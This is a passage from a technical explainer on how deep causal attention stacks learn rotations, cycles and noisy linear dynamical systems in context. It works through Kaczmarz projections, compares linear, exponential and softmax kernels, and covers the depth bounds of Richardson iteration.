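| Layer 1 | (0, 0) | (0.250, 0.433) | (−0.500, 0) | (−0.750, −1.299) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 0) | (0.250, 0.433) | (−0.625, −0.217) | (−0.375, −1.083) |
| Layer 3 | (0, 0) | (0.250, 0.433) | (−0.625, −0.217) | (−0.313, −0.974) |
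| Layer 4 | (0, 0) | (0.250, 0.433) | (−0.625, −0.217) | (−0.313, −0.974) |
| True next token | (0.500, 0.866) | (−0.500, 0.866) | (−1, 0) | (−0.500, −0.866) |
| Remaining error | 1 | 0.866 | 0.433 | 0.217 |

The predictions converge from left to right, but to values that still contain some error. Only more tokens can remove this error, however many layers the model has.

### One pass of the Kaczmarz method

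Let $u_t^*$ be the final prediction at position $t$. To see what the stack has computed, collect the corrections up to position $t$ in a matrix,

$$W_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}(x_{s+1}-u_s^*)\,x_s^\top,\qquad W_0=0.$$

The formula for the final predictions then becomes $u_t^*=W_{t-1}x_t$, and the matrix follows the rule

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+(x_{t+1}-W_{t-1}x_t)\,x_t^\top .$$

So the stack predicts as if it kept a running estimate $W_t$ of $W$. It applies the estimate to the current token, compares the result with the next token, and makes the smallest change to the estimate that would have given the right answer. No position stores $W_t$ itself, because the stack uses only the products of $W_t$ with tokens.

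Stefan Kaczmarz proposed this method in 1937 for solving linear equations. Each transition supplies the equations $Wx_t=x_{t+1}$ for the unknown entries of $W$. As *Survey of a class of iterative row-action methods* (Ferreira, Acebrón and Monteiro, 2024) explains, the solutions of one equation form a hyperplane, and each step projects the current estimate onto the next hyperplane. The classical method cycles through the equations until the estimate satisfies all of them, but the stack goes through the prompt only once, in order, even if it has extra layers.

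In a single pass, a full correction fits the newest pair exactly, but later corrections can disturb that fit unless their keys are at right angles to the earlier key. *SWGDN* (2026) describes this weakness for a related kind of layer. A least-squares fit would satisfy all noise-free transitions at once.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues linked causal masks to this kind of pass before Sander and Peyré did. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023), they studied prompts made of separate input–output pairs. They proved that deep linear attention converges to the least-squares solution when all the examples can attend to one another. Under a causal mask, it converges to the result of one online gradient step per example, with step size $1/\|x\|^2$ (the Kaczmarz update). In Sander and Peyré's setting, by contrast, the inputs follow a rule that makes convergence provable.

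### Convergence for every orthogonal matrix

The update has a simple effect on the error of the estimate. Since $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$,

$$W_t-W=(W_{t-1}-W)\,P_t,\qquad P_t=I-x_tx_t^\top .$$

The matrix $P_t$ is the projection that removes the component along $x_t$. Starting from $W_0=0$, this gives

$$W_t-W=-W\,P_1P_2\cdots P_t .$$

Every new token removes one direction from the remaining error. Sander and Peyré prove in their Theorem 2 that for every orthogonal $W$ and every unit-length starting token $x_1$, $u_t^*-x_{t+1}$ goes to zero as the prompt grows. For almost all choices of $W$ and $x_1$, the estimate $W_t$ also converges to $W$ exponentially fast.

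The rate comes from the fact that the tokens are themselves generated by $W$. Since $x_s=W^{s-1}x_1$, each projection is a rotated copy of the first, $P_s=W^{s-1}P_1W^{-(s-1)}$. Most of the factors $W$ cancel in the product:

$$W_t-W=-\bigl(W(I-x_1x_1^\top)\bigr)^t\,W^{-(t-1)} .$$

The last factor preserves lengths, so the powers of $W(I-x_1x_1^\top)$ determine how fast the error shrinks. In the long run, each token multiplies the error by about the spectral radius of this matrix, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

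That radius is below one unless some eigenvector of $W$ is perpendicular to $x_1$. Suppose $y$ is an eigenvector of $W(I-x_1x_1^\top)$ whose eigenvalue has absolute value one. Multiplication by $W$ preserves length, so the projection must also preserve the length of $y$. Then $y$ must be perpendicular to $x_1$, so the projection leaves it unchanged and $y$ is an eigenvector of $W$. For a random $W$ and a random $x_1$, the probability that $W$ has such an eigenvector is zero.

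The exceptional cases do not harm the predictions. Suppose that $W$ rotates two planes in four-dimensional space by the same angle. The sequence then stays in one plane, so $W_t$ cannot capture how $W$ acts outside it, but no prediction depends on this. Sander and Peyré cover these cases with a theorem of Kwapień and Mycielski about sequences of unit vectors whose inner products depend only on the distance between positions. The theorem uses the spectral measure, which records the frequencies present in the inner products. *Frame Properties of Effective Stationary Sequences* (2026) states that the Kaczmarz method succeeds for such a sequence exactly when this measure is either spread evenly over all frequencies or concentrated on a set of total length zero. A matrix $W$ produces only finitely many frequencies, so the second condition holds.

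For linear attention, Pythagoras' theorem gives a shorter proof and a useful bound. Measure the error of the estimate by the sum of its squared entries, which starts at $d$ for an orthogonal $d\times d$ matrix. The projection at position $t$ lowers this sum by $\|(W_{t-1}-W)x_t\|^2$, which is exactly the squared prediction error at that position. The total can't fall below zero, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\|x_{t+1}-u_t^*\|^2\le d .$$

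The individual errors therefore go to zero. In 15 dimensions, the squared error averaged over the first 1,000 positions is at most 0.015 for any angles of $W$.

### How fast the error falls

For a rotation of the plane by an angle $a$, the product of projections has a closed form. The resulting rate follows from Sander and Peyré's formula, although they do not work out this example themselves. The prediction error at position $t$ is the length of $P_1\cdots P_{t-1}x_t$. The projection $P_{t-1}$ acts first and leaves the part of $x_t$ perpendicular to $x_{t-1}$, whose length is $|\sin a|$. Each of the remaining $t-2$ projections moves the vector from one perpendicular direction to the next, at an angle $a$ to it, and so multiplies its length by $|\cos a|$. From the second token on, the error is therefore

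$$\|x_{t+1}-u_t^*\|=|\sin a|\;|\cos a|^{\,t-2}.$$

| Angle | Error after 2 tokens | After 3 | After 4 | Further tokens needed to halve the error | Tokens until error is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 | exact after one | 3 |
| 60° | 0.866 | 0.433 | 0.217 | 1 | 9 |
| 30° | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.375 | about 5 | 30 |
| 5° | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.086 | about 180 | 570 |

The least-squares predictor is exact after three tokens in every row, because two independent transitions determine a $2\times2$ matrix.

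The small starting error at 5 degrees is also misleading, because after two tokens the stack predicts $\cos(5°)\,x_2$, which is almost a copy of the last token. Repeating that token would give the same error to three decimal places. Halving the error takes about 180 more tokens, or two and a half full turns. The error falls just as slowly at angles near 180 degrees, where the stack's prediction after two tokens is roughly the negative of the last token.

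The slowdown occurs because neighbouring tokens are nearly parallel, so neighbouring equations are nearly the same and each projection moves the estimate only a little. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the same slowdown for ordinary linear systems and show that visiting the equations in random order can help. Strohmer and Vershynin proposed choosing equations at random, favouring those with larger coefficients. *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence* reports that earlier numerical experiments had found quite dramatic improvement from random order. A causal stack cannot use random order because the mask fixes the sequence.

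In higher dimensions the slowest part of the estimate can take even longer to converge. The nonzero eigenvalues of $W(I-x_1x_1^\top)$ are those of $W$ with the row and column for the direction $x_1$ removed. *Spectral Radii of Truncated Circular Unitary Matrices* (Gui and Qi, 2017) proves that when large random unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of orthogonal ones, are truncated this way, the spectral radius is typically about $1/d^2$ below one. If real matrices behave similarly, the slowest part of $W_t-W$ needs on the order of $d^2$ tokens to shrink by a constant factor, whereas least squares needs about $d+1$ tokens in total. The effect on predictions is milder because the sequence has only small components along the slowest directions.

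Sander and Peyré computed the final predictions for random 15-dimensional matrices and found the exponential decay that the theorem predicts, averaging over five sequences. This checks the formula for the infinitely deep stack but doesn't test how a trained network behaves.

Ding and colleagues' experiments show more clearly how much the causal mask increases the error. They used 16-dimensional inputs and noise-free labels, so 16 examples normally determine the answer. With 40 examples, the error of the constructed causal stack stayed above 0.1 however many layers they added, while the error with full attention kept falling. Even at infinite depth, the causal version needed more than 100 examples to bring its error below 0.01. It did worse when they shifted all inputs in the same direction, which makes them more nearly parallel.

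They also trained 24-layer softmax Transformers on the same kind of regression. A causal model that reused one layer throughout had an error of 0.19, in line with the construction. A causal model with separate weights for each layer had an error of only 0.016, which suggests that the Kaczmarz pass is far from the best that a causal Transformer can do. The corresponding model with full attention among the examples had an error of 0.0025, so the mask still raised the error.

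### Noise, token length and depth

The theorem assumes that every transition follows $W$ exactly. If a transition is noisy, the update fits the noise along with the rule, because it makes the newest equation hold exactly. For a rotation by 5 degrees, the next prediction then contains 99.6% of that noise, because the inner product of neighbouring tokens is 0.996. A least-squares fit averages the noise over many transitions, but the Kaczmarz step never gets smaller, so a longer prompt does not average the noise out. Ferreira and colleagues describe the same behaviour for equations that contradict one another, where the estimate always stays some distance from the least-squares solution.

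Constant token length matters just as much, because the step size of 1 works due to $\|x_t\|^2=1$ at every position. If each token were 10% longer than the last, the squared length would exceed 2 from the fifth token on, and further layers would then make the prediction diverge instead of converge. If all tokens have the same length $r$, a step size of $1/r^2$ restores the result, but no single step size gives exact stopping when the lengths vary.

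The construction also takes a lot of computation. At 1,000 tokens, each of its 1,000 layers compares about half a million pairs of positions in each of two heads, for a total of about a billion comparisons. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a memory forward, needs only one layer for this task if its memory is a matrix, although Sander and Peyré suspected that recurrent networks would need more layers. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (Zou, Ren and Liu, 2026) introduces such a layer, which divides each correction by the squared length of the key. Given the augmented tokens, and without its optional forgetting and damping, this layer performs the same pass with 1,000 small matrix updates. The stack's depth therefore comes from using ordinary attention with identical layers, not from the prediction problem. For noisy linear systems, another attention construction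 needs a depth that grows only logarithmically with the prompt length.

A stack of fixed depth also fails on ever longer prompts. For a plane rotation, the first layer adds up $t-1$ weighted successors, and its prediction is about $t/2$ times as long as the correct token, or about 500 times as long at 1,000 tokens. A second layer overcorrects, giving a vector that is about $t^2/8$ times as long as the correct token and points the wrong way. For any fixed number of layers $n$, the error grows roughly like $t^n$. The order of the two limits in the theorem therefore matters, because this construction's predictions diverge if the limits are taken in the opposite order. Softmax attention keeps the sums bounded by turning them into averages, but the computation no longer stops exactly after $t$ layers.

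## Periodic sequences and the choice of attention

A linear attention stack can predict rotations because a single matrix maps each token to the next, but most cycles of tokens have no such matrix. One example is the cycle $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,1)$, $c=(-1,0)$. Since $c=-a$, a matrix that sends $a$ to $b$ must send $c$ to $-b=(0,-1)$, but the token after $c$ is $a$. Almost any cycle of more than $d$ tokens in $d$ dimensions has the same problem, because $d$ linearly independent tokens and their successors already determine the whole matrix.

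Sander and Peyré get around this by replacing the inner product with the kernel

$$k(x,y)=e^{\langle x,y\rangle},$$

which is what exponential attention computes. With this kernel, causal kernel descent can learn every cycle of distinct tokens of length one.

### Features that the exponential supplies

A kernel is an inner product of features, $k(x,y)=\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(y)\rangle$. The power series of the exponential shows what the features are here:

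$$e^{\langle x,y\rangle}=1+\langle x,y\rangle+\tfrac12\langle x,y\rangle^2+\tfrac16\langle x,y\rangle^3+\cdots$$

In the plane, $\langle x,y\rangle^2$ is the inner product of $(x_1^2,\sqrt2\,x_1x_2,x_2^2)$ with the same expression in $y$. Higher powers work the same way, so $\varphi(x)$ contains a constant, the coordinates of $x$, and all products of coordinates, with smaller factors for longer products. The list is infinite, but the network doesn't have to compute it because it uses only the numbers $k(x,y)$.

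For a token vector $x$ of length one, the squared length of $\varphi(x)$ is $e\approx2.718$. The constant contributes 1, the coordinates together contribute 1, and the products of coordinates, which carry all the nonlinear information, contribute the remaining 0.718.

Distinct tokens of length one have linearly independent features. Suppose that some combination $\sum_i a_i\varphi(x_i)$ were zero. Then $\sum_i a_ie^{\langle x_i,y\rangle}$ would be zero for every $y$. Choose $y=rx_j$ and let $r$ grow. The inner product of $x_j$ with itself is 1, and its inner product with every other token is smaller. If $a_j$ were not zero, the term $a_je^r$ would eventually dominate the sum, and the sum could not stay at zero. So $a_j=0$ for every $j$.

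So for any finite set of such tokens and any choice of successors, some linear map $W$ satisfies $W\varphi(x_i)=x_{i+1}$. This rule is linear in the features of the tokens, though not in the tokens themselves, and the construction for rotations works with $\varphi(x_t)$ in place of $x_t$. The step size becomes $1/e$ because $k(x_t,x_t)=e$ at every position.

Let $r_t=x_{t+1}-u_t^*$ be the error of the infinitely deep stack at position $t$. These errors follow the recursion

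$$r_t=x_{t+1}-\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}e^{\langle x_t,x_s\rangle-1}\,r_s .$$

The sum is the prediction itself. It adds up the errors at earlier positions, each weighted by how similar the token there was to the current one. For the cycle $a,b,c$, the two kernels give these error lengths:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | a | b | c | a | b | c | a | b | c |
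| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.07 | 1.37 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The linear stack keeps overwriting what it learned at $a$ with what it learns at $c$, and vice versa, so its errors never disappear. The exponential stack has nearly learned the cycle by the end of the third round.

The rule $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$ still allows only one successor per token. The cycle $a,a,b$ violates this because $a$ is followed by both $a$ and $b$. Stacking each token with its predecessor fixes this because the three resulting pairs are distinct. Each pair has length $\sqrt2$, so dividing by $\sqrt2$ restores the unit length that the theorem needs.

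### Why one period shrinks the error

Sander and Peyré prove in Theorem 4 that the prediction error falls exponentially with prompt length. As with rotations, the estimation error is $W_t-W=-W\,P_1\cdots P_t$, where $P_s$ is now the projection that removes the component along $\varphi(x_s)$. With period $p$, the projections repeat every $p$ tokens, so it is enough to study the product $\Pi=P_1\cdots P_p$ on the space spanned by the $p$ features.

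A projection shortens every vector except those perpendicular to the direction it removes. A vector that keeps its full length under $\Pi$ must therefore be perpendicular to $\varphi(x_p)$, then to $\varphi(x_{p-1})$, and so on back to $\varphi(x_1)$. The only such vector in the space they span is zero. Since this space has finite dimension, there is a constant $c<1$ such that $\Pi$ shrinks every vector in it to at most $c$ times its length. After $m$ periods, the error is at most $c^m$ times its initial size. For the factor $c$, Sander and Peyré rely on *Kaczmarz algorithm in Hilbert space* (Haller and Szwarc, 2005), which characterises the sequences of vectors for which such projections recover every element of the space.

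The shortest interesting cycle alternates between $x$ and $-x$. In the recursion, a pair of equal tokens has weight 1 and a pair of opposite tokens has weight $e^{-2}\approx0.135$.

| Position | Current token | Prediction | True next token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 | $-x$ | 1 |
| 2 | $-x$ | $-0.135\,x$ | $x$ | 1.135 |
| 3 | $x$ | $-0.846\,x$ | $-x$ | 0.154 |
| 4 | $-x$ | $0.979\,x$ | $x$ | 0.021 |

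From the second position on, each new token multiplies the error by $e^{-2}$. The prediction at position 2 is worse than predicting zero, because the only transition so far started from $x$, and the stack applies a little of it to $-x$. At position 3, $x$ appears again, and the stack retrieves most of what followed it the first time.

Linear attention predicts this cycle exactly from the second position on. One transition is enough because a linear rule that maps $x$ to $y$ must also map $-x$ to $-y$. The exponential kernel does not impose this constraint, so the stack mostly needs a separate example of what follows each token. Its predictions become reliable only once the whole cycle has appeared in the prompt. A pseudorandom number generator also repeats eventually, but its period can be far longer than any prompt, so the theorem is of little use there.

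Later rounds remove the error faster when the tokens are more distinct. For a cycle of two tokens at an angle $\theta$, each further token multiplies the error by $e^{\cos\theta-1}$. This factor is 0.37 at a right angle but 0.996 at 5 degrees. Multiplying the queries by a number $\beta>1$ sharpens the kernel to $e^{\beta\langle x,y\rangle}$ and lowers the factor to $e^{\beta(\cos\theta-1)}$. As $\beta$ grows, the stack behaves more like a lookup table, mixing up different tokens less but also learning less from similar ones.

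### Rotations without a period

The exponential kernel can also represent linear rules, since the coordinates of $x$ are among its features. If the rotation angle is a rational fraction of a full turn, the sequence is periodic and Theorem 4 applies. For other angles, the sequence never returns to the same token, its features span an infinite-dimensional space, and the projections have no period.

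Theorem 3 covers all these cases. The inner product of two tokens depends only on how far apart they are, so the same is true of their features, and their spectral measure again decides whether the method converges. For a plane rotation by $\theta$, after scaling the features to length one,

$$\langle\varphi(x_1),\varphi(x_{t+1})\rangle/e=e^{\cos t\theta-1}=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}c_k\,e^{ikt\theta}.$$

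The frequencies are the multiples of $\theta$. Frequency zero has 47% of the weight, $\pm\theta$ has 42%, $\pm2\theta$ has 10%, and all the others together have less than 2%. The linear kernel has only the frequencies $\pm\theta$.

Kwapień and Mycielski (2001), in *On the Kaczmarz algorithm of approximation in infinite-dimensional spaces*, call a sequence of unit vectors effective if successive projections along it recover every vector in the space. The features meet their criterion in the same way as the tokens did for linear attention. The set of frequencies is now infinite but countable, so it still has total length zero. For a rotation with several angles, the frequencies are whole-number combinations of the angles, and the same argument applies. The features are therefore effective, so each row of $W_t$ converges to the corresponding row of $W$, and the prediction error goes to zero.

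This argument gives no rate. It guarantees convergence in the limit but does not say how many tokens the stack needs. A rotation by 60 degrees shows how much slower the exponential kernel can be, even when the sequence is periodic:

| Tokens seen | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
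| Exponential | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The linear stack's error halves with every token because the stack only has to find a matrix. With the exponential kernel, the error stays large until the sequence has gone around the hexagon once.

The Pythagoras argument for linear attention provides a bound here too, although Sander and Peyré do not use it. The features have squared length $e$ and the squared error of the estimate starts at $\|W\|^2$, so

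$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\|x_{t+1}-u_t^*\|^2\le e\,\|W\|^2 .$$

For an orthogonal matrix in $d$ dimensions, the right-hand side is $ed$. In 15 dimensions, the squared error averaged over the first 1,000 positions is therefore at most 0.041. The bound does not determine at which positions the errors occur. It applies to rotations and, more generally, to any rule that is linear in the features with finite $\|W\|$, if all tokens have length one.

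All of this assumes there is no noise. In *Stability of the Kaczmarz Reconstruction for Stationary Sequences*, Camrud, Camrud and colleagues (2019) prove that the reconstruction can diverge even when the squares of the noise terms have a finite sum. They restore convergence for certain kinds of noise by giving later corrections less weight.

### Softmax attention and the start token

Softmax attention divides the exponential weights at each position by their sum. This does not change the final predictions, which satisfy

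$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}k(x_t,x_s)\,(u_s^*-\mathbf 1_{s<t}\,x_{s+1})=0$$

at every position $t$. Dividing the equation by a positive number leaves its solution unchanged. Theorems 3 and 4 therefore hold for softmax attention as well.

This cancellation requires both heads of a layer to divide by the same number. The first head compares $x_t$ with $x_1,\dots,x_t$, so its sum includes the term $e^{\langle x_t,x_t\rangle}=e$. The second head compares $x_t$ with the predecessors $x_0,\dots,x_{t-1}$, so its sum lacks this term. The start token $x_0=0$ would contribute only $e^0=1$ instead. The construction therefore uses the extra numbers in the augmented tokens to raise the start token's score from 0 to 1. The start token then contributes $e$ to the sum but adds nothing to the prediction, because its value is zero.

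This trick works because all tokens have length 1. For tokens of length 2, the missing term would be $e^4\approx55$, so the extra score would have to be 4. If the lengths varied, no fixed score would be right at every position. The constant length also lets exponential attention use a single step size and stop exactly after $t$ layers.

With softmax attention, the iteration does not reach the final prediction exactly after a finite number of layers. The diagonal entry of its matrix at position $t$ is the weight that the token gives itself. This weight varies with position, so no single step size cancels all the diagonal entries, whereas $1/e$ does for exponential attention. The weight is at least $1/t$, since no token matches $x_t$ better than $x_t$ itself. From this, Sander and Peyré conjecture that the remaining distance to the final prediction after $n$ layers is of order $(1-1/t)^n$,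 which is small if $n$ is much larger than $t$. Eigenvalues describe the iteration in the long run, but the error of a triangular iteration can first grow for many layers.

On long periodic prompts, however, a few softmax layers can be enough. For the cycle $x,-x$ with step size 1, the first layer outputs a weighted average of successors, which approaches

$$\frac{e-e^{-1}}{e+e^{-1}}=\tanh 1\approx0.76$$

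times the correct next token as the prompt grows. Each further layer removes the same share of the remaining error, so six layers leave an error of about 0.0002. The first layer of exponential attention, by contrast, gives a vector about $0.43t$ times as long as the correct token, or about 430 times at 1,000 tokens.

The softmax calculation extends to every cycle the theorem covers. As the prompt grows, all tokens of the cycle occur almost equally often, so the attention averages converge. Each layer then multiplies the errors by a fixed matrix whose eigenvalues are at least 0 and below 1. The depth needed for a given accuracy depends on the tokens in the cycle, not on prompt length. So for softmax attention on periodic sequences, one can take the limits of depth and prompt length in either order, although Sander and Peyré prove only one order.

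| | Linear | Exponential | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | Exponential decay for almost all | Convergence, no rate | Convergence, no rate |
| Cycles of distinct unit tokens | Fails in general | Exponential decay | Exponential decay |
| Layers to reach the final prediction at position $t$ | $t$ | $t$ | Never exact in general |
| Fixed depth, growing prompt | Usually diverges | Usually diverges | Stays bounded |

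Other researchers have built the recursion for $r_t$ into a new kind of layer. DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that corrects a memory matrix at every token. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) identifies this correction as a Kaczmarz step and observes that each row of the matrix learns separately from the same keys. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) adds an exponential kernel. The resulting layer subtracts a weighted average of earlier corrections from each new value. This matches the formula for $r_t$, except that the layer's weights add up to one.

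### Sander and Peyré's experiments

To check Theorem 4, Sander and Peyré drew random cycles of 20 to 40 tokens in 15 dimensions and computed the final predictions. The error, averaged over five sequences, fell exponentially with prompt length. Each cycle had more tokens than dimensions, so a linear rule would typically fail on it.

A second experiment used a nonlinear rule in four dimensions that neither theorem covers. The rule treats the token as two complex numbers and applies a fixed change of coordinates. It then doubles each number's angle, adds a constant to that angle, and reverses the change of coordinates. The error again went to zero. Sander and Peyré take this as a sign that the method may work for more general rules.

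The bound on the squared errors explains this result. In the changed coordinates, each complex number $z$ keeps a constant size $\rho$ along a sequence, and the rule sends it to $e^{i\theta}z^2/\rho$. This is a quadratic polynomial, and the exponential kernel contains all products of two coordinates. The rule also preserves the length of the token, so the squared errors have a finite sum and must go to zero. The stack receives the true current token each time and only has to predict one step ahead. Long-range forecasts would still be hard, because each step doubles the angle and any small error in it.

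In the third experiment, they set the weights of a six-layer softmax model to those of the construction, then trained it on random rotations in 15 dimensions. They used 60% of the 4,096 sequences for training, and each training sequence had 100 tokens. Training made the model much more accurate, and from about 20 tokens on, it also beat the infinitely deep construction.

This shows that the construction is far from the best use of six layers, at least for rotations. The comparison favours the trained model, because its training sequences all followed a linear rule and its weights could adapt to that, whereas the construction has to work for arbitrary cycles too. For these linear sequences, a least-squares fit of a matrix would be exact after 16 tokens. Training also started from the constructed weights, so the experiment does not show whether training from random weights would find a similar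 solution.

### The same kernels on separate examples

The idea of reading attention as a kernel method predates its use for sequences. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, studied prompts made of separate pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, followed by an input whose label is missing. If the attention weights are the values of a kernel $k$, each layer can update a function $f$ by

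$$f(x)\;\leftarrow\;f(x)+\eta\sum_{i}k(x,x_i)\,\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr).$$

This is gradient descent on the squared error, applied directly to the function instead of to parameters. All examples can attend to one another, so later layers take true gradient steps.

Cheng and colleagues study labels drawn from a Gaussian process, a random function whose kernel specifies how strongly its values at any two inputs are correlated. They prove that if the attention uses the same kernel, the prediction approaches the best possible one as layers are added. They also trained models on labels from three such processes, using input vectors of length one. Among the attention types other than softmax, the one whose kernel matched the process was usually the most accurate.

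On labels from the exponential kernel, whether softmax or exponential attention was more accurate depended on the number of layers and examples. With three layers, softmax was more accurate once the prompt had six or more examples. With six layers and 14 examples, the two were almost equally accurate. With only six examples, exponential attention was the most accurate from five layers on. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently. The alternating cycle fits the first part of this conjecture, since a few softmax layers nearly solve the cycle on a long prompt, while exponential attention needs as many layers as there are tokens.

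One head can also use a linear kernel while another uses an exponential one. Together they implement gradient descent with the sum of the two kernels, and training can adjust how much each contributes. On data that combined a linear and an exponential part, the two-headed model did better than both single-headed ones. This suggests a way to avoid the trade-off in the hexagon example, where the linear kernel learned much faster but could represent only linear rules.

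This work differs from next-token prediction mainly in the causal mask. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with part of the value matrix fixed at zero, the gradient step is a stationary point of the training loss. Gradient descent would therefore stay there if it arrived. It consistently arrived in their experiments, but the proof does not guarantee that it always will.

### Where softmax beats linear attention

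More recent experiments suggest that softmax attention helps mainly because it can adjust how local its comparisons are. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) gave a single attention layer 100 labelled points on a sphere and asked it to classify a new point. Each point's class was determined by which of five centres, hidden from the model, was closest. They prove that a softmax layer can take one gradient step with a Gaussian kernel, which for vectors of length one equals the exponential kernel up to a constant factor. The softmax sum also makes the step size depend on how many examples lie near the new point.

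The trained softmax layers mostly behaved this way and classified more accurately than linear ones. A linear layer could misclassify a point even when the prompt contained that same point with its label, because many fairly close points from another class together outweighed it. This happened especially with classes that occupied small, crowded regions.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the two advantages separately by removing them one at a time. With the kernel width fixed at a poor value, the adaptive step size did not help much. With a well-chosen width but a fixed step size, accuracy almost matched that of full softmax, though the predictions were less confident. So most of the gain in accuracy came from the kernel width, whose role $\beta$ played in the cycles above. Some trained models instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels.

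Attention can also build nonlinear features explicitly. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets negative attention weights to zero and uses on the order of $\log m$ layers to compute $1,x,x^2,\dots,x^m$ exactly for every input $x$ in the prompt. A final linear attention layer then fits a polynomial with one preconditioned gradient step, which works here because the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

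The construction needs more heads as the prompt gets longer, but in practice a fixed number of heads gave similar results. When trained on random polynomials of degree four, a softmax model and a model with the constructed architecture reached comparable errors. A purely linear model did about as well on short prompts but improved less as the prompts grew.

For linear rules, however, linear attention can outperform softmax attention. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, it did so consistently on linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and the gap narrowed as the prompts became longer.

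## Noisy linear systems and the depth they need

The stacks for rotations and cycles fit the newest transition exactly, so they copy any noise in it. Suppose now that every transition is noisy,

$$x_t=Wx_{t-1}+\xi_t,\qquad x_0=0,$$

where the $\xi_t$ are independent Gaussian vectors with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Even a model that knew $W$ could do no better than predict $Wx_T$, because nothing in the prompt reveals the next noise term. A model that does not know $W$ has to estimate it, so the error of interest is the squared distance between its prediction and $Wx_T$.

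Least squares averages the noise over all transitions, and on long prompts its squared error in one dimension is about $\sigma^2/T$. With

$$X_T=\frac1T\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}x_ix_i^\top,\qquad C_T=\frac1T\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}x_{i+1}x_i^\top,$$

the least-squares prediction is $C_TX_T^{-1}x_T$. Linear attention computes averages like $C_T$ easily. The difficult part is the inverse.

In *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Lu and colleagues ask how many layers this takes. They assume that

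$$w_{\min}I\prec W\prec w_{\max}I,\qquad 0<w_{\min}<w_{\max}<1,$$

which means that $W$ is symmetric and all its eigenvalues lie between the two bounds. Such a matrix shrinks every vector and never rotates the plane, so the assumption excludes all the rules of the rotation theorem. On the other hand, different matrices need not commute. Without noise the states would fade to zero. The noise keeps them moving in every direction, and their spread settles at a level that depends on $W$.

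The theorems concern a network's worst-case error over all allowed matrices $W$, where the error for each $W$ is the squared error averaged over the noise.

### One layer cannot rescale for every system

In one dimension with unit noise, the variance of the states approaches $1/(1-w^2)$. One gradient step from zero, with the gradient's sum divided by $T$, then predicts about $\eta w/(1-w^2)$ times the current token. This is right only if $\eta=1-w^2$.

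| $w$ | Variance of the states | Step size needed | Prediction with $\eta=0.91$ | Prediction with $\eta=0.19$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.91 | $0.30\,x_T$ | $0.06\,x_T$ |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.19 | $4.31\,x_T$ | $0.90\,x_T$ |

Theorem 2 of Cole and colleagues covers a slightly more flexible linear layer, which on long prompts predicts

$$\frac{aw+b}{1-w^2}\,x_T$$

for two numbers $a$ and $b$ determined by the weights. The second number lets the layer suit two systems at once. With $a=-0.17$ and $b=0.324$ it is right at both 0.3 and 0.9, but at $w=0.6$ it predicts $0.35\,x_T$ instead of $0.6\,x_T$. To be right for every $w$, the line $aw+b$ would have to coincide with the curve $w-w^3$, and between 0 and 1 a line meets that curve at most twice. The worst-case error therefore stays above a positive constant however long the prompt is. Extra heads of the same kind do not help, since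 their contributions add up to a single $a$ and a single $b$.

The proof assumes that the layer has no feed-forward network and that its query does not use $x_{T-1}$. It also assumes bounded weights, although the constant does not depend on the bound. Cole and colleagues expect the same result for general linear layers and in higher dimensions but do not prove it.

Independent input–output pairs do not cause this problem, because their inputs come from the same distribution whatever the rule is, so the weights can store the right rescaling. The worst-case error of a single linear layer over rules then approaches zero as prompts get longer, and *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* proves that a trained softmax layer also converges to the best possible predictor. In a sequence, the spread of the inputs depends on the rule. The noise-free results for one layer avoided this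 difficulty by their choice of rules and first tokens. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) reports a related structural limit for one linear layer when the examples are trajectories of Markov chains.

### Richardson iteration, one step per layer

To apply $X_T^{-1}$ without computing it, we can solve the equation $X_Tz=x_T$ step by step. Richardson iteration starts from $z_0=0$ and repeats

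$$z_{\ell}=z_{\ell-1}+\alpha\,(x_T-X_Tz_{\ell-1}).$$

Each step adds $\alpha(x_T - X_Tz)$ to $z$. After $\ell$ steps, the error is $(I-\alpha X_T)^\ell$ times the initial error, so it shrinks exponentially if $\alpha$ is small enough.

Cole and colleagues use linear attention that divides each sum by the number of tokens. Each token $(0,0,x_t,x_{t-1})$ has room for two copies of the running solution $z_t$.

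| Layer | Query at $t$ | Key at $s$ | Value at $s$ | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | $z_t$ | $x_{s-1}$ | $-\alpha x_{s-1}$ | $-\alpha X_tz_t$ |
| Last | $z_t$ | $x_{s-1}$ | $x_s$ | $C_tz_t$ |

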